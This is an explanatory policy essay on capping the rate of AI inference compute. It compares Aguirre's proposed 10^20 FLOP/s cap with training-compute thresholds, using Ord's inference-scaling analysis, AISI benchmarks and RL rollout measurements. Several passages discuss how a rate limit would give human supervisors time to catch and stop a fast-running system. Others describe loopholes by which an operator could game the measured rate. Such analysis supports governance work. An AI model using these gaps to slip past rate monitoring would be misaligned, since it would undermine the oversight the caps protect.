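# Capping the rate of inference compute: how a limit on running AI systems would work, and how it compares with a limit on training

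## What is a cap on the rate of inference, and who has proposed one?

A cap on the rate of inference would be a legal limit on how much computation per second a company may use to run an AI system. Rules that use computing power to pick out AI systems are mostly based on the total computation that went into making the system, which is an amount rather than a rate.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Developers train the model by running it over enormous amounts of text, measuring how badly it predicts what comes next, and repeatedly making small adjustments to the numbers to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. Its input and output text is split into tokens, each about a short word or part of one. The model produces one token at a time, adding each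 to its input before producing the next, so longer answers take more computation, and writing out pages of reasoning before answering takes even more.

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number AI chips handle. The speed of computation is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. People often confuse the two because "FLOPs" can stand for either. An H100, the Nvidia chip common in AI data centres in early 2025, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at full speed. One H100 could therefore perform 10^20 FLOP in a little over a day, but reaching a speed of 10^20 FLOP/s would take a hundred thousand of them.

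For language models there is a handy rule: each token costs about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Inside the model, each parameter multiplies some incoming number, and the chip adds the product to a running sum, which makes one multiplication and one addition. "Active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore spends about 2 × 10^11 FLOP on a token and 2 × 10^14 on a thousand-token answer. If it writes fifty tokens a second, it is running at about 10^13 FLOP/s. (Training costs roughly three times as much per token, since the model has to work backwards through its errors as well as forwards through the text.)

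The rule's most important omission is attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The compute this takes grows with the length of the input, and the parameter count does not capture it. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, the rule gives 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Attention adds about 2.6 million FLOP for every earlier token, which is negligible for a short question but exceeds the rule's figure once the input passes about 53,000 tokens, the length of a short book. The rule also covers only one token, so calculating the total compute requires counting all the tokens, including those in the question, in hidden reasoning, and in any parallel attempts that the system discards before it shows the user one answer.

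### Aguirre's two caps

The most explicit proposal for a cap on the rate of inference comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He made it in March 2025 in a book-length essay, Keep the Future Human. He presents the essay as his own opinion and not the institute's official position, though he calls the two compatible.

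He mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which he believes nobody could control. In "How to not build AGI", the eighth chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he asks the jurisdictions that host AI systems to impose two hard limits. The first caps the total computation behind any output of an AI model at 10^27 FLOP, and the second caps the rate of computation used to produce outputs at 10^20 FLOP/s. Both figures are starting points that regulators could adjust. He also wants developers to report the compute used by any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. They would begin with good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually attach cryptographically attested totals to each output.

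Aguirre also proposes a softer limit between the reporting duty and the caps. He wants strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous (his definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Developers could avoid it by showing that their system is small, and the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human set the threshold for "small" at no more than a tenth of the caps. The thresholds are as follows.

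| | Total computation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Highest possible safe harbour from strict liability | 10^26 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Cap | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

A system that exceeds either cap falls into RT-4, the top tier of his risk classification, which prohibits both training and deployment until an international agreement lifts the cap. The tier's wording is slightly ambiguous. It covers "any model that also exceeds" one of the two numbers, and "also" could mean that only systems already in the tier below, for fully fledged AGI, can reach RT-4. But the chapter's limits apply to any AI model's output, with no test of capability, which suggests that any system above a cap belongs in RT-4.

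Aguirre acknowledges in Keep the Future Human that compute caps are imprecise, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. He writes that unless the caps were quite low, they would probably not prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, so he pairs them with the liability rules and a licensing system. He favours limiting compute because inspectors can measure it. The specialised chips are also scarce and expensive, a handful of firms make them, and they could carry hardware controls that enforce a limit directly.

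### Everything behind an output, or only the training?

The plan describes the cumulative cap in two ways, and the difference affects how much the rate cap has to limit. The chapter's formal provision limits "the total compute going into any AI model output", which includes both training the model and the inference that led up to the output. Appendix B, where Aguirre sketches how a government might put the plan into practice, gives the same 10^27 figure as a limit "for training", as do the RT-4 tier and the chapter's closing summary.

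The gap appears with long-running agents. It is easy to miss because today's training runs use far more compute than any single answer. Suppose a company legally trains a model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, then runs it on a research problem at just under 10^20 FLOP/s. After forty days, the system has used about another 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each step builds on the last and no human has significantly changed the input along the way (Aguirre stops the tally where someone has), the total compute behind the latest output is about 1.15 × 10^27 FLOP. That output is illegal under the chapter's provision but legal under Appendix B.

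So under the broader version, the cumulative cap already limits inference, but only after weeks or months, and the rate cap adds a limit on bursts. Under the training-only version, a company could run a legal model indefinitely, and only the rate cap would limit how much computation it used on a problem. Legislators would have to choose one version, and I think most readers would agree that Aguirre wants the broader one, since it is in the provision he asks them to adopt.

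Appendix B also covers limits on training in much more detail than limits on inference. In its first step, the US executive branch asks companies to halt any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. This step includes no request to slow down systems already running. In the second step, developers register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chip makers build in extra verification for fast-linked clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, with a remote "governor" who regularly gives permission for further computation. This supervision covers inference only because the same clusters can be used for both training and inference. Later steps add an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee both training and inference. It could lower the limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. Aguirre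 never describes an official telling a provider that its deployed system is running too fast.

*A Narrow Path*, which he endorses, has similar aims and also calls for a prohibition. He describes it as more centralised than his own plan because it would route all frontier development through a single international entity. He argues that his own plan needs less political will.

### Where does 10^20 come from?

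Aguirre notes briefly that 10^27 FLOP was more than any AI system had used in training at the time, and that a larger or smaller number might prove justified as people learn how capability scales with computation. He gives no reason for 10^20 FLOP/s in either the chapter or the appendixes.

Earlier versions of the essay do contain an argument about speed, but it supports a much lower limit. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, called for an indefinite limit on the computation used to train a neural network and a limit on how fast such a network runs. He wanted to stop at roughly the level of the day, which he put at about 10^25 FLOP for training (the estimated figure for OpenAI's GPT-4) and 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for running. A footnote on falling hardware prices mentions "a 10 petaFLOP computation limit" (10^16 FLOP/s). A 2024 revision keeps that figure as the cluster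 speed at which stricter verification begins. By March 2025 that threshold had risen to 10^18 FLOP/s, and the cap was 10^20 FLOP/s.

The older figure was Aguirre's estimate of the computing rate at which a model like GPT-4 handles text as fast as a human. He noted that it also matched very rough estimates of the human brain's computing capacity. He argued that with a limit near that rate, the most powerful and general parts of an AI system "would not dramatically outstrip humans", and people could stay meaningfully involved in what it did. That argument does not apply to a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, which by his estimate is between ten thousand and a hundred thousand times human speed.

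The true multiple is probably even larger, because the estimate looks too high. Aguirre based it partly on a leaked figure of 560 TFLOP (560 trillion operations) per token for GPT-4, which he multiplied by the seven or so tokens per second that he took to match human thought. By the 2-FLOP rule, 560 trillion operations per token would mean 280 trillion active parameters. The number usually reported from the leak is 280 billion, which gives 560 billion operations, so the figure he used seems to be a thousand times too high. His other calculation uses the combined rated speed of the 128 chips said to be necessary for satisfactorily fast inference, but such an installation serves many users at once. With the per-token figure corrected, one human-speed stream of GPT-4's text takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and a system at the cap could run some 25 million of them. A much larger model, or one that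 generates thousands of hidden tokens for each visible one, would lower the multiple, but lowering it to one would take a very large increase in model size or hidden tokens.

One could also derive 10^20 from the cumulative cap, though Aguirre does not spell this out. In every row of the table above, the total divided by the rate is 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Aguirre makes the connection for the bottom pair in his note on the reporting thresholds, where he writes that a cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s would reach the training figure in several months. By the same arithmetic, a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s could train a model up to the cumulative cap in just under four months. If the number came from this calculation, the rate cap is the speed of a machine that could build the largest permitted model in that time. That might be convenient for inspectors, who would have one class of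 cluster to watch, but it gives no reason to think that inference becomes dangerous at that speed rather than at a tenth of it or ten times it.

Even the size of that machine depends on the numerical precision at which operations are counted. Aguirre's note equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100 chips or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, the latter worth some $5 million. At that rate, the cap corresponds to 100,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s. But a B200 is only a little over twice as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers. It is ten times as fast only when it uses less precise 4-bit numbers, which are easier to multiply. On 16-bit numbers the cap would correspond to about 44,000 B200s. In 2023 Aguirre suggested standardising on 16-bit operations, with conversion factors for other precisions. The 2025 cap includes no such specification, so the number of B200s it allows is uncertain by a factor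 of about four, even if no one tries to evade it.

### What the law counts instead

AI statutes that use a computing threshold apply it to training. The EU AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when the cumulative computation used for training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a lower training figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both aimed at the developers of the most advanced models, set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training.

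The European count includes some inference. A recital of the AI Act includes computation spent on improving a model before deployment, and gives the generation of synthetic data as an example. When a developer runs one model to write training text for another, that inference therefore counts towards the new model's total. The computation the new model later uses to answer customers does not count. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on grounds such as its test results or its number of users, so heavy use might indirectly draw the Commission's attention. In California, a developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a transparency report, and this duty is the same however many chips the model then runs on.

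In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre objects that the AI Act is weakly enforced against American firms, exempts military AI, and does nothing to stop anyone from developing superintelligence outside Europe. He thinks better of the American executive order 14110 of October 2023, which required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, though he wants something stronger to replace it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

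That order required companies to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". Aguirre's cap is the same figure, and he may have had the order in mind, though he does not cite it as his source. The order applied the figure to a cluster's capacity, whether or not it was in use, and required only a report. Aguirre would apply it to the speed at which a particular system produces its outputs, and forbid anything faster.

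## Why limit inference when training is already the thing counted?

Training thresholds rely on the fact that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so the training figure gives a regulator a rough idea of which models to worry about. There are three arguments for limiting inference as well, each based on something the training figure misses. First, extra inference can make up for less training. Second, the rate of inference determines how much AI work gets done in a day, and so how well people can keep up with it. Third, reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers build their best models, consists largely of running a model. The arguments are independent, and only some of them support a limit on the rate of inference.

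### Making up for training with inference

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has worked out the first argument in most detail. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, starts from a chart that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first "reasoning" model. On a hard mathematics test, o1's score rose when OpenAI gave the model more reinforcement learning, and it also rose when OpenAI let the model spend more computation on each question. Earlier research on this trade-off suggested that ten times the inference on a task helps about as much as three to ten times the pre-training (the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text). Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier version of the analysis, gives a rule of thumb, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

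effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, is run with 10,000 times the usual inference, the rule adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to the exponent. The model should then perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP, close to the 10^27 that Ord gives for this case. It would outperform models that the European and Californian thresholds would catch, even though its own training compute is still 10^24 FLOP.

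Whether anyone can afford to use far more inference per answer depends on how many answers they need. Ord approximates the computation a model uses over its lifetime, leaving out constant factors, as ND + post-training + dNI, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers it gives and I the number of tokens per answer. For a model of GPT-4's class he takes N = 10^12, D = 10^13 and I = 10^3. With these values, the model uses more computation on answers than on pre-training only after it has given ten billion answers. A company that multiplied the inference behind every answer by 10,000 at that scale would ruin itself financially, but someone with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before the cost became noticeable compared with that of training. Ord therefore expects the threat to appear first on a small number of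 important tasks. His examples include people seeking information for chemical or biological weapons, who need high performance only a few times.

He also sees limits to what extra inference can do. Many techniques for using it reach a plateau, beyond which more computation achieves nothing, and raising the plateau takes research. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where the task has many steps. Heavily trained models benefit from it too, so the most capable systems will probably still be heavily trained. For these reasons, he concludes in the later of his two papers that regulators need not abandon training thresholds.

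All of this concerns what Ord calls inference-at-deployment, the computation used to serve users' requests. He distinguishes it from inference-during-training, such as generating synthetic data, which the EU's figure already includes.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list four ways a system can become more capable than its counted training compute would lead one to expect. Three are forms of training that a legislature could cover with better counting rules: fine-tuning (a further, smaller round of training), using an existing model to teach a new one, and enlarging a trained model instead of starting afresh. The fourth, inference, is harder to cover because it happens after training compute has been counted. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that two to three orders of magnitude of extra inference usually reduce the training needed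 by about two orders of magnitude, after which the gains tend to level off. In mathematics and coding, five to six orders of magnitude of extra inference reduce it by three to four. These estimates fit Ord's figure of 0.7, but his figure and theirs both draw on the same 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

One proposed remedy is to convert the extra inference behind each request into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the model's total. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the proposal sets normal inference at about 10^11 FLOP per request. That baseline looks too low, because at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, such a model spends roughly that much on a single token. An ordinary thousand-token answer would use about a thousand times the baseline, and the conversion would then count the 10^24 model as a 10^26 one.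 To work, the proposal would need a baseline for whole answers.

Pistillo and Villalobos themselves raise two doubts. Developers may find the manoeuvre uneconomic because it makes every answer more expensive, and in mathematics and coding a regulator would have to watch hundreds of fairly small models. Ord's arithmetic weakens the first doubt for anyone with only a few problems to solve.

### What more inference buys

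The conversion rates above come from research published in 2021 and 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured the effect on recent models. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported on hacking exercises in which AISI allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the full budget cost around $10.

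When capability grows logarithmically with inference compute, halving the compute removes only the capability that the last doubling added. A limit therefore has to be very tight before it reduces capability much.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measures the effect by task length. For each model, it estimates the longest cybersecurity task the model can complete at least 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions.

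The benefit of more inference compute varies a great deal by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), the technical paper behind much of AISI's work, compares six models' results on five sets of problems at evaluators' usual budgets with their results at 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the sample had only twelve problems and the models differed widely. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Scores on two software benchmarks rose by about 1 point or less beyond the usual budgets, which were already large, and scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, barely rose. In half the runs, the experimenters told the model whether each answer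 was right, which real users often cannot do.

Newer models generally gain more from a large inference budget. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 many times on FrontierMath in 2025, and its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* concluded that another hundred attempts would not turn up many more solvable problems. On the twelve problems that McFadyen and colleagues used, GPT-5 again levelled off early, while most of the later models were still improving at larger budgets.

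A harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), consists of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

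Spending appears to have risen elevenfold for two and a half times the solutions, but Epoch AI says the extra attempts were unsystematic and leaves a proper test of inference scaling to future work. The costs of individual attempts are more informative. Every successful attempt at the three additional problems cost more than $300, from $363 to $1,384, so the standard budget would have cut each of them short. On the other 63 problems, larger budgets and repeated attempts produced no solutions. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Those solutions came from outside Epoch AI's attempts, so they don't show how many more problems Astra would have solved with a bigger budget.

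### A total or a rate?

These experiments vary how much computation a model may use on a task, but not how fast it may use it. A system that runs at a tenth of the speed for ten times as long uses the same total, and nothing in the results suggests that it would do worse. Astra found its two benchmark proofs in 15 and 16 hours, so it could have run at a quarter of the speed and still finished each within the 72 hours allowed.

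McFadyen and colleagues come closest to addressing speed when they compare using a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with using the same number on ten shorter attempts, at least one of which must succeed.

| | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts, same total |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
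| TerminalBench (software) | 65.7% | 72.0% |

Running ten attempts in parallel takes ten times the compute rate of a single attempt, but running them one after another takes no more than the single rate and succeeds just as often. A rate cap would therefore delay the answer without making it less likely. Long single attempts, which need only a modest rate, are also becoming more effective relative to parallel ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain less from splitting the compute budget across several attempts, and three of the newest did worse on FrontierMath when they split it.

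These amounts of compute are tiny compared with what Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a 50-million-token attempt by a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 10^19 FLOP, which a system running at the cap would perform in a tenth of a second. Even in the extreme version of Ord's example, where a GPT-4-class model generates as many tokens to answer a single question as it was trained on, the total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or a little over two days at the cap.

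So the evidence on inference scaling supports a limit on totals more directly than a limit on rates. But simply adding inference to training, as the broader version of Aguirre's cumulative cap does, would not be enough. Suppose the model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally spends 2 × 10^14 FLOP on an answer. Using 10,000 times as much inference, or 2 × 10^18 FLOP, raises the total behind the answer by only about two parts in a million, yet by Ord's estimate the model then performs like one trained with nearly a thousand times the computation. This is because a FLOP spent on a specific task improves performance on that task far more than a FLOP spent on general training. A cumulative limit would therefore need something like Pistillo and Villalobos's conversion, or a separate, much lower limit on the inference behind a single task.

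A rate cap does limit capability on one kind of task, where a late answer is worthless. The most compute a system can use on such a task is the capped rate multiplied by the time available. For example, an intruder who must exploit a flaw before the owner repairs it cannot make up for a slow system by waiting.

### Speed and the number of copies

The argument specific to a rate cap is that it limits how much AI work can happen before people have time to react. A developer needs a vast number of chips to train a frontier model, and the same chips can start running copies of it on the day training ends. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there would be "millions" of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Ord treats the number of copies as a key parameter for governance because it largely determines how strongly a new model affects the world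 when it arrives.

The relation to a rate cap is simple. If n copies each produce s tokens per second and each token costs c FLOP, the system runs at

R = n × s × c

A cap on R limits the system to R/c tokens per second, however the operator divides them among copies. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens for the same piece of work because it relies on long reasoning, the same chips can handle 1% as many tasks at once. Ord points out that one could equally describe this as the same number of copies working at a hundredth of the speed. Either way, the amount of human-equivalent work per day falls by a factor of 100.

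He sees a possible benefit in this. If the first AI systems to match human workers need enormous amounts of inference, they may at first cost more than the workers, which would give governments and safety researchers some time to examine the systems before they spread. That delay would shrink as costs fell. A rate cap would impose a similar delay by law.

A cap on the rate of compute can give people time to intervene, which a cumulative cap cannot. Suppose a project takes 10^23 FLOP. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the system finishes in about 17 minutes, so a supervisor who takes a short break could miss the whole run. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it takes eleven and a half days, which leaves time to read the intermediate results, notice that something has gone wrong and stop it. Both runs use the same total compute, so a cumulative cap would not distinguish between them. The slower pace helps only if someone is monitoring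 the run.

A cap also has a weakness, because it limits only the product of n, s and c and lets the operator choose the mix. Ten thousand copies at human speed use compute at the same rate as a hundred copies at a hundred times human speed. A large staff could follow the slow copies one by one, but no staff of any size could follow even one fast copy in real time. Small models make the problem worse. A model with a billion active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens a second uses only 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, well below every limit that Aguirre has suggested since 2023, and no human can read that fast. If the aim is for people to keep up with a single stream of output, the law should limit tokens or actions per second directly.

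FLOP/s measures collective output. A commenter in the forum discussion *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that we should compare AIs with humans on this measure. If all AI systems together performed far more operations per second than all human brains (about 8 × 10^24, assuming roughly 10^15 per person), AI thinking would in an important sense be faster than ours, whatever the speed of any one chip.

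On that view a rate cap is the right kind of limit, but 10^20 FLOP/s looks too high. By the previous section's arithmetic, it would allow some 25 million human-speed streams of GPT-4's text, more than enough for the "millions" of copies that prompted the concern. There is also less evidence for this argument than for the one about inference scaling. The benchmark studies count only tokens and successes, whereas a defender of the rate cap would most want a test of whether supervisors catch more mistakes when a system runs more slowly.

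### Slowing reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Each adjustment changes the model, so the next step needs new attempts. Generating attempts is inference, even though it happens during training, so a law that slowed inference might also slow the development of more capable models.

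Engineers trying to speed this process up have measured how much of it consists of running the model. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that a mathematics model spent 91% of reinforcement-learning time writing attempts, and a coding model 84%, when the limit on answers was 16,000 tokens. The share was over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found a share of 65 to 72%, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) found 58 to 71% for a model with 7 billion parameters. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar range and links the differences to answer length.

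When answers are short, updating a model's weights can even take longer than generating text. In the first stage of training described in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generating text took 23% of the time for the larger of two models, and updating its weights took 41%. In the second stage, which had much longer chains of reasoning, generating text took 87%.

These figures are shares of time, but a rate cap limits operations. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that chips generating text spend much of their time waiting, because they have to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token. They also wait for one another. In one step recorded in *EfficientRollout*, 99% of the answers were complete within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. In a step described in *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

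Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as writing it, so writing accounts for about a quarter of the operations if the developer trains once on every token the model writes, and more if the developer throws many attempts away. The chips run well below full speed during the writing phase, so a cap on the operations actually performed would affect that phase less than the time figures suggest. A cap based on the rated speed of the whole cluster, which Keep the Future Human offers as an approximation for steady inference, would count the idle chips too.

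If a cap did slow the writing, it would slow training a lot. When writing takes 70% of a step, halving its speed makes the whole step last 1.7 times as long. Speeding up the writing also has a large effect. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts* used a faster method of generating text to cut the writing phase from 100 seconds per step to 57, and the whole step ran 1.41 times as fast.

Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, though, would slow training very little. Ord estimates that the post-training of xAI's Grok 4, most of it reinforcement learning, took roughly 10^26 FLOP. A cluster running at the cap would finish that in less than twelve days. At 10^18 FLOP/s, where Aguirre's reporting requirement begins, it would take more than three years. A legislature that wanted the cap to slow training would have to set it much closer to 10^18 FLOP/s and state that the attempts a model writes during training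 count as outputs.

One reason to limit inference is a loop that Ord calls iterated distillation and amplification. The developer gives a model extra inference to raise its performance above its normal level, trains a new model to match that performance without the extra inference, and repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game of Go this way. It started from random play, and after 36 hours it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours it was beating that version by 100 games to none. Nobody knows whether language models could improve in the same way, and Ord takes the lack of any visible success so far as a reason for doubt. If they could, a company might go through many rounds before any outsider knew, because the EU's duties would begin only when the company placed the model on the European market. A rate cap that covered internal use would apply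 while the loop was running.

### Ord's objection to counting inference

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord considers adding deployment inference to the training threshold but writes that this "would face serious problems". Existing thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models. A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but its inference compute depends on how it is used, so the same model could fall below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord also considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models specially trained to benefit from long reasoning, but he concedes that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear.

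A rate cap avoids part of this problem because it sets a single limit for whatever model is running, without sorting models into dangerous and harmless ones. Nobody has to predict at release how much inference future users will buy, or work out how much training a given amount of inference is equivalent to, which differs between mathematics and medicine.

An inference cap is openly a rule about use, which makes it harder to check than a training cap. The authorities can check a training total once, but they would have to check an inference rate for as long as the system ran. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, they would have to check it wherever somebody ran a copy. Ord notes that operators can spread inference over many sites much more easily than training, which makes it harder to monitor through data centres. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, he recommends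 that regulators judge models by how they perform with plenty of inference, not that they limit how fast operators run them. He points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference into account.

The lower the legislature sets the cap, the more serious the problem of use becomes. At 10^20 FLOP/s, it would concern only operators with about 100,000 H100s or the equivalent, who are few enough to inspect. At 10^16 FLOP/s, the figure in Aguirre's earlier argument about human pace, anyone with more than ten H100s could break the law.

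## How would the rate be measured across a series of outputs?

Whether someone with a dozen H100s would break a cap of 10^16 FLOP/s depends on how the law measures the rate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that existing compute thresholds do not cover inference, so regulators have no official method to borrow. The fullest attempt at a definition, in Appendix A of *Keep the Future Human*, is less than a page long, and its wording gives absurd results in some ordinary situations.

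### From a causal graph to a rate

Aguirre starts with what he calls the compute causal graph of an output, the set of all digital computations whose results, had they been different, could have changed the output. For a chatbot's answer, the graph includes the model's work on the answer, the model's training and the preparation of the training data. If another AI model wrote part of the input or the training data, the graph also includes that model's work and training, and so on backwards. The tracing stops where a human has made "a significant change to the input". The operator must include any earlier computation that could physically have affected the output, unless there is a clear reason to believe it had no effect.

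The total computation in the graph is the Output Compute, in FLOP. The Inference Compute Rate is the speed at which Output Compute grows over a series of outputs. If C(n) is the Output Compute of the nth output and t(n) is the time at which it appears, then

R(n) = [C(n) − C(n−1)] / [t(n) − t(n−1)]

Suppose an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, runs on a model with 49 billion active parameters and uses 50,000 tokens over the 500 seconds before its next output. By the 2-FLOP rule, each token takes 9.8 × 10^10 FLOP, so the agent adds 4.9 × 10^15 FLOP in that time. Dividing by 500 seconds gives a rate of 9.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 10^13. The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is ten million times as high.

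Training compute normally cancels out because it is part of both C(n) and C(n−1), but it does not cancel when the agent calls a model it has not used before. If the agent asks a second model, trained with 10^25 FLOP, to check its work for the next output, the second model's training enters the graph. Over 500 seconds, the formula then gives 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which is 200 times the cap, though the chips have done hardly any more work than before. Over the same interval, calling any new model trained with more than 5 × 10^22 FLOP would break the cap, including some models below the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. The formula can also give a negative rate, because Output Compute falls when a person sets the agent a new task and the earlier work drops out of the graph.

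Aguirre cannot have intended either result. He describes the rate as "the compute used to produce the next output" divided by the interval, and says that for a network running steadily it is roughly the speed of the cluster. Both remarks make sense only if the rate excludes training and counts new work. A statute should define the rate in those terms, not as a change in Output Compute.

### When does one output end and the next begin?

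Aguirre does not define an output, which could be a token, a message to the user, or an action such as sending an email. For an agent that writes a steady 100 tokens a second, the choice does not affect the measured rate, because one token in a hundredth of a second gives the same 9.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

Most systems work less evenly. Suppose the agent first has to read a 100,000-token document. A model has to write tokens one at a time but can read many at once, so ten H100s might process the document in two seconds. Not counting attention, the reading takes 9.8 × 10^15 FLOP, or 4.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If each token counts as an output, the rate for the first token written is 500 times the agent's usual rate. If only the finished message counts as an output, the average rate across reading and writing is about 2.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

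Treating messages or actions as outputs can greatly inflate the measured rate when two of them come close together. Suppose the agent writes two emails, spending 25,000 tokens on each, and sends them a millisecond apart at the end of the 500 seconds. It wrote the second email after finishing the first, so the computation for the second could not have changed the first and counts only toward the second. The formula therefore divides 2.45 × 10^15 FLOP by one millisecond, giving 2.45 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This exceeds Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, even though the agent was working at about 1% of one H100's full speed.

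Counting only the operations after the first email went out would fix this but open a loophole. An operator could let a system work for hours, send a one-word status message, and then send the real result immediately afterwards. Hardly any of the work would then count towards either output.

An operator could also lower the measured rate by holding back a finished result. If the agent waits another 500 seconds before sending its message, its rate halves, although its chips worked just as fast. Whether this is cheating depends on the purpose of the cap. The delay gives people time to step in before the agent acts, provided they can see what it is about to do, but it doesn't limit how much the system can work out in a short burst.

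Streaming makes the boundary even harder to draw, because a chatbot that shows its answer word by word is still computing the end while the user reads the beginning. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design that handles this. Each chip sends its data with a log of the FLOP that could have influenced it. A log sent at the start of a stream would miss the work done during the stream, so the chip adds an allowance for that work in advance. If the work exceeds the allowance, the chip has to stop the stream.

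### Over what period should the law average?

A simpler rule would average the system's computation over a fixed period, regardless of the gaps between outputs. The legislature would have to choose the period. Suppose the cap is 10^20 FLOP/s, and a system runs at 10^21 FLOP/s for one minute and rests for nine. It would comply if the period were ten minutes, but its active minute would exceed the cap tenfold if the period were one minute.

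A longer measurement period lets an operator with spare chips do more in a single burst. A million H100s have a combined top speed of about 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times the cap.

| Averaging period | Computation allowed at 10^20 FLOP/s | Shortest time in which a million H100s could perform it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10^20 FLOP | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 minute | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | 6 seconds |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 minutes |
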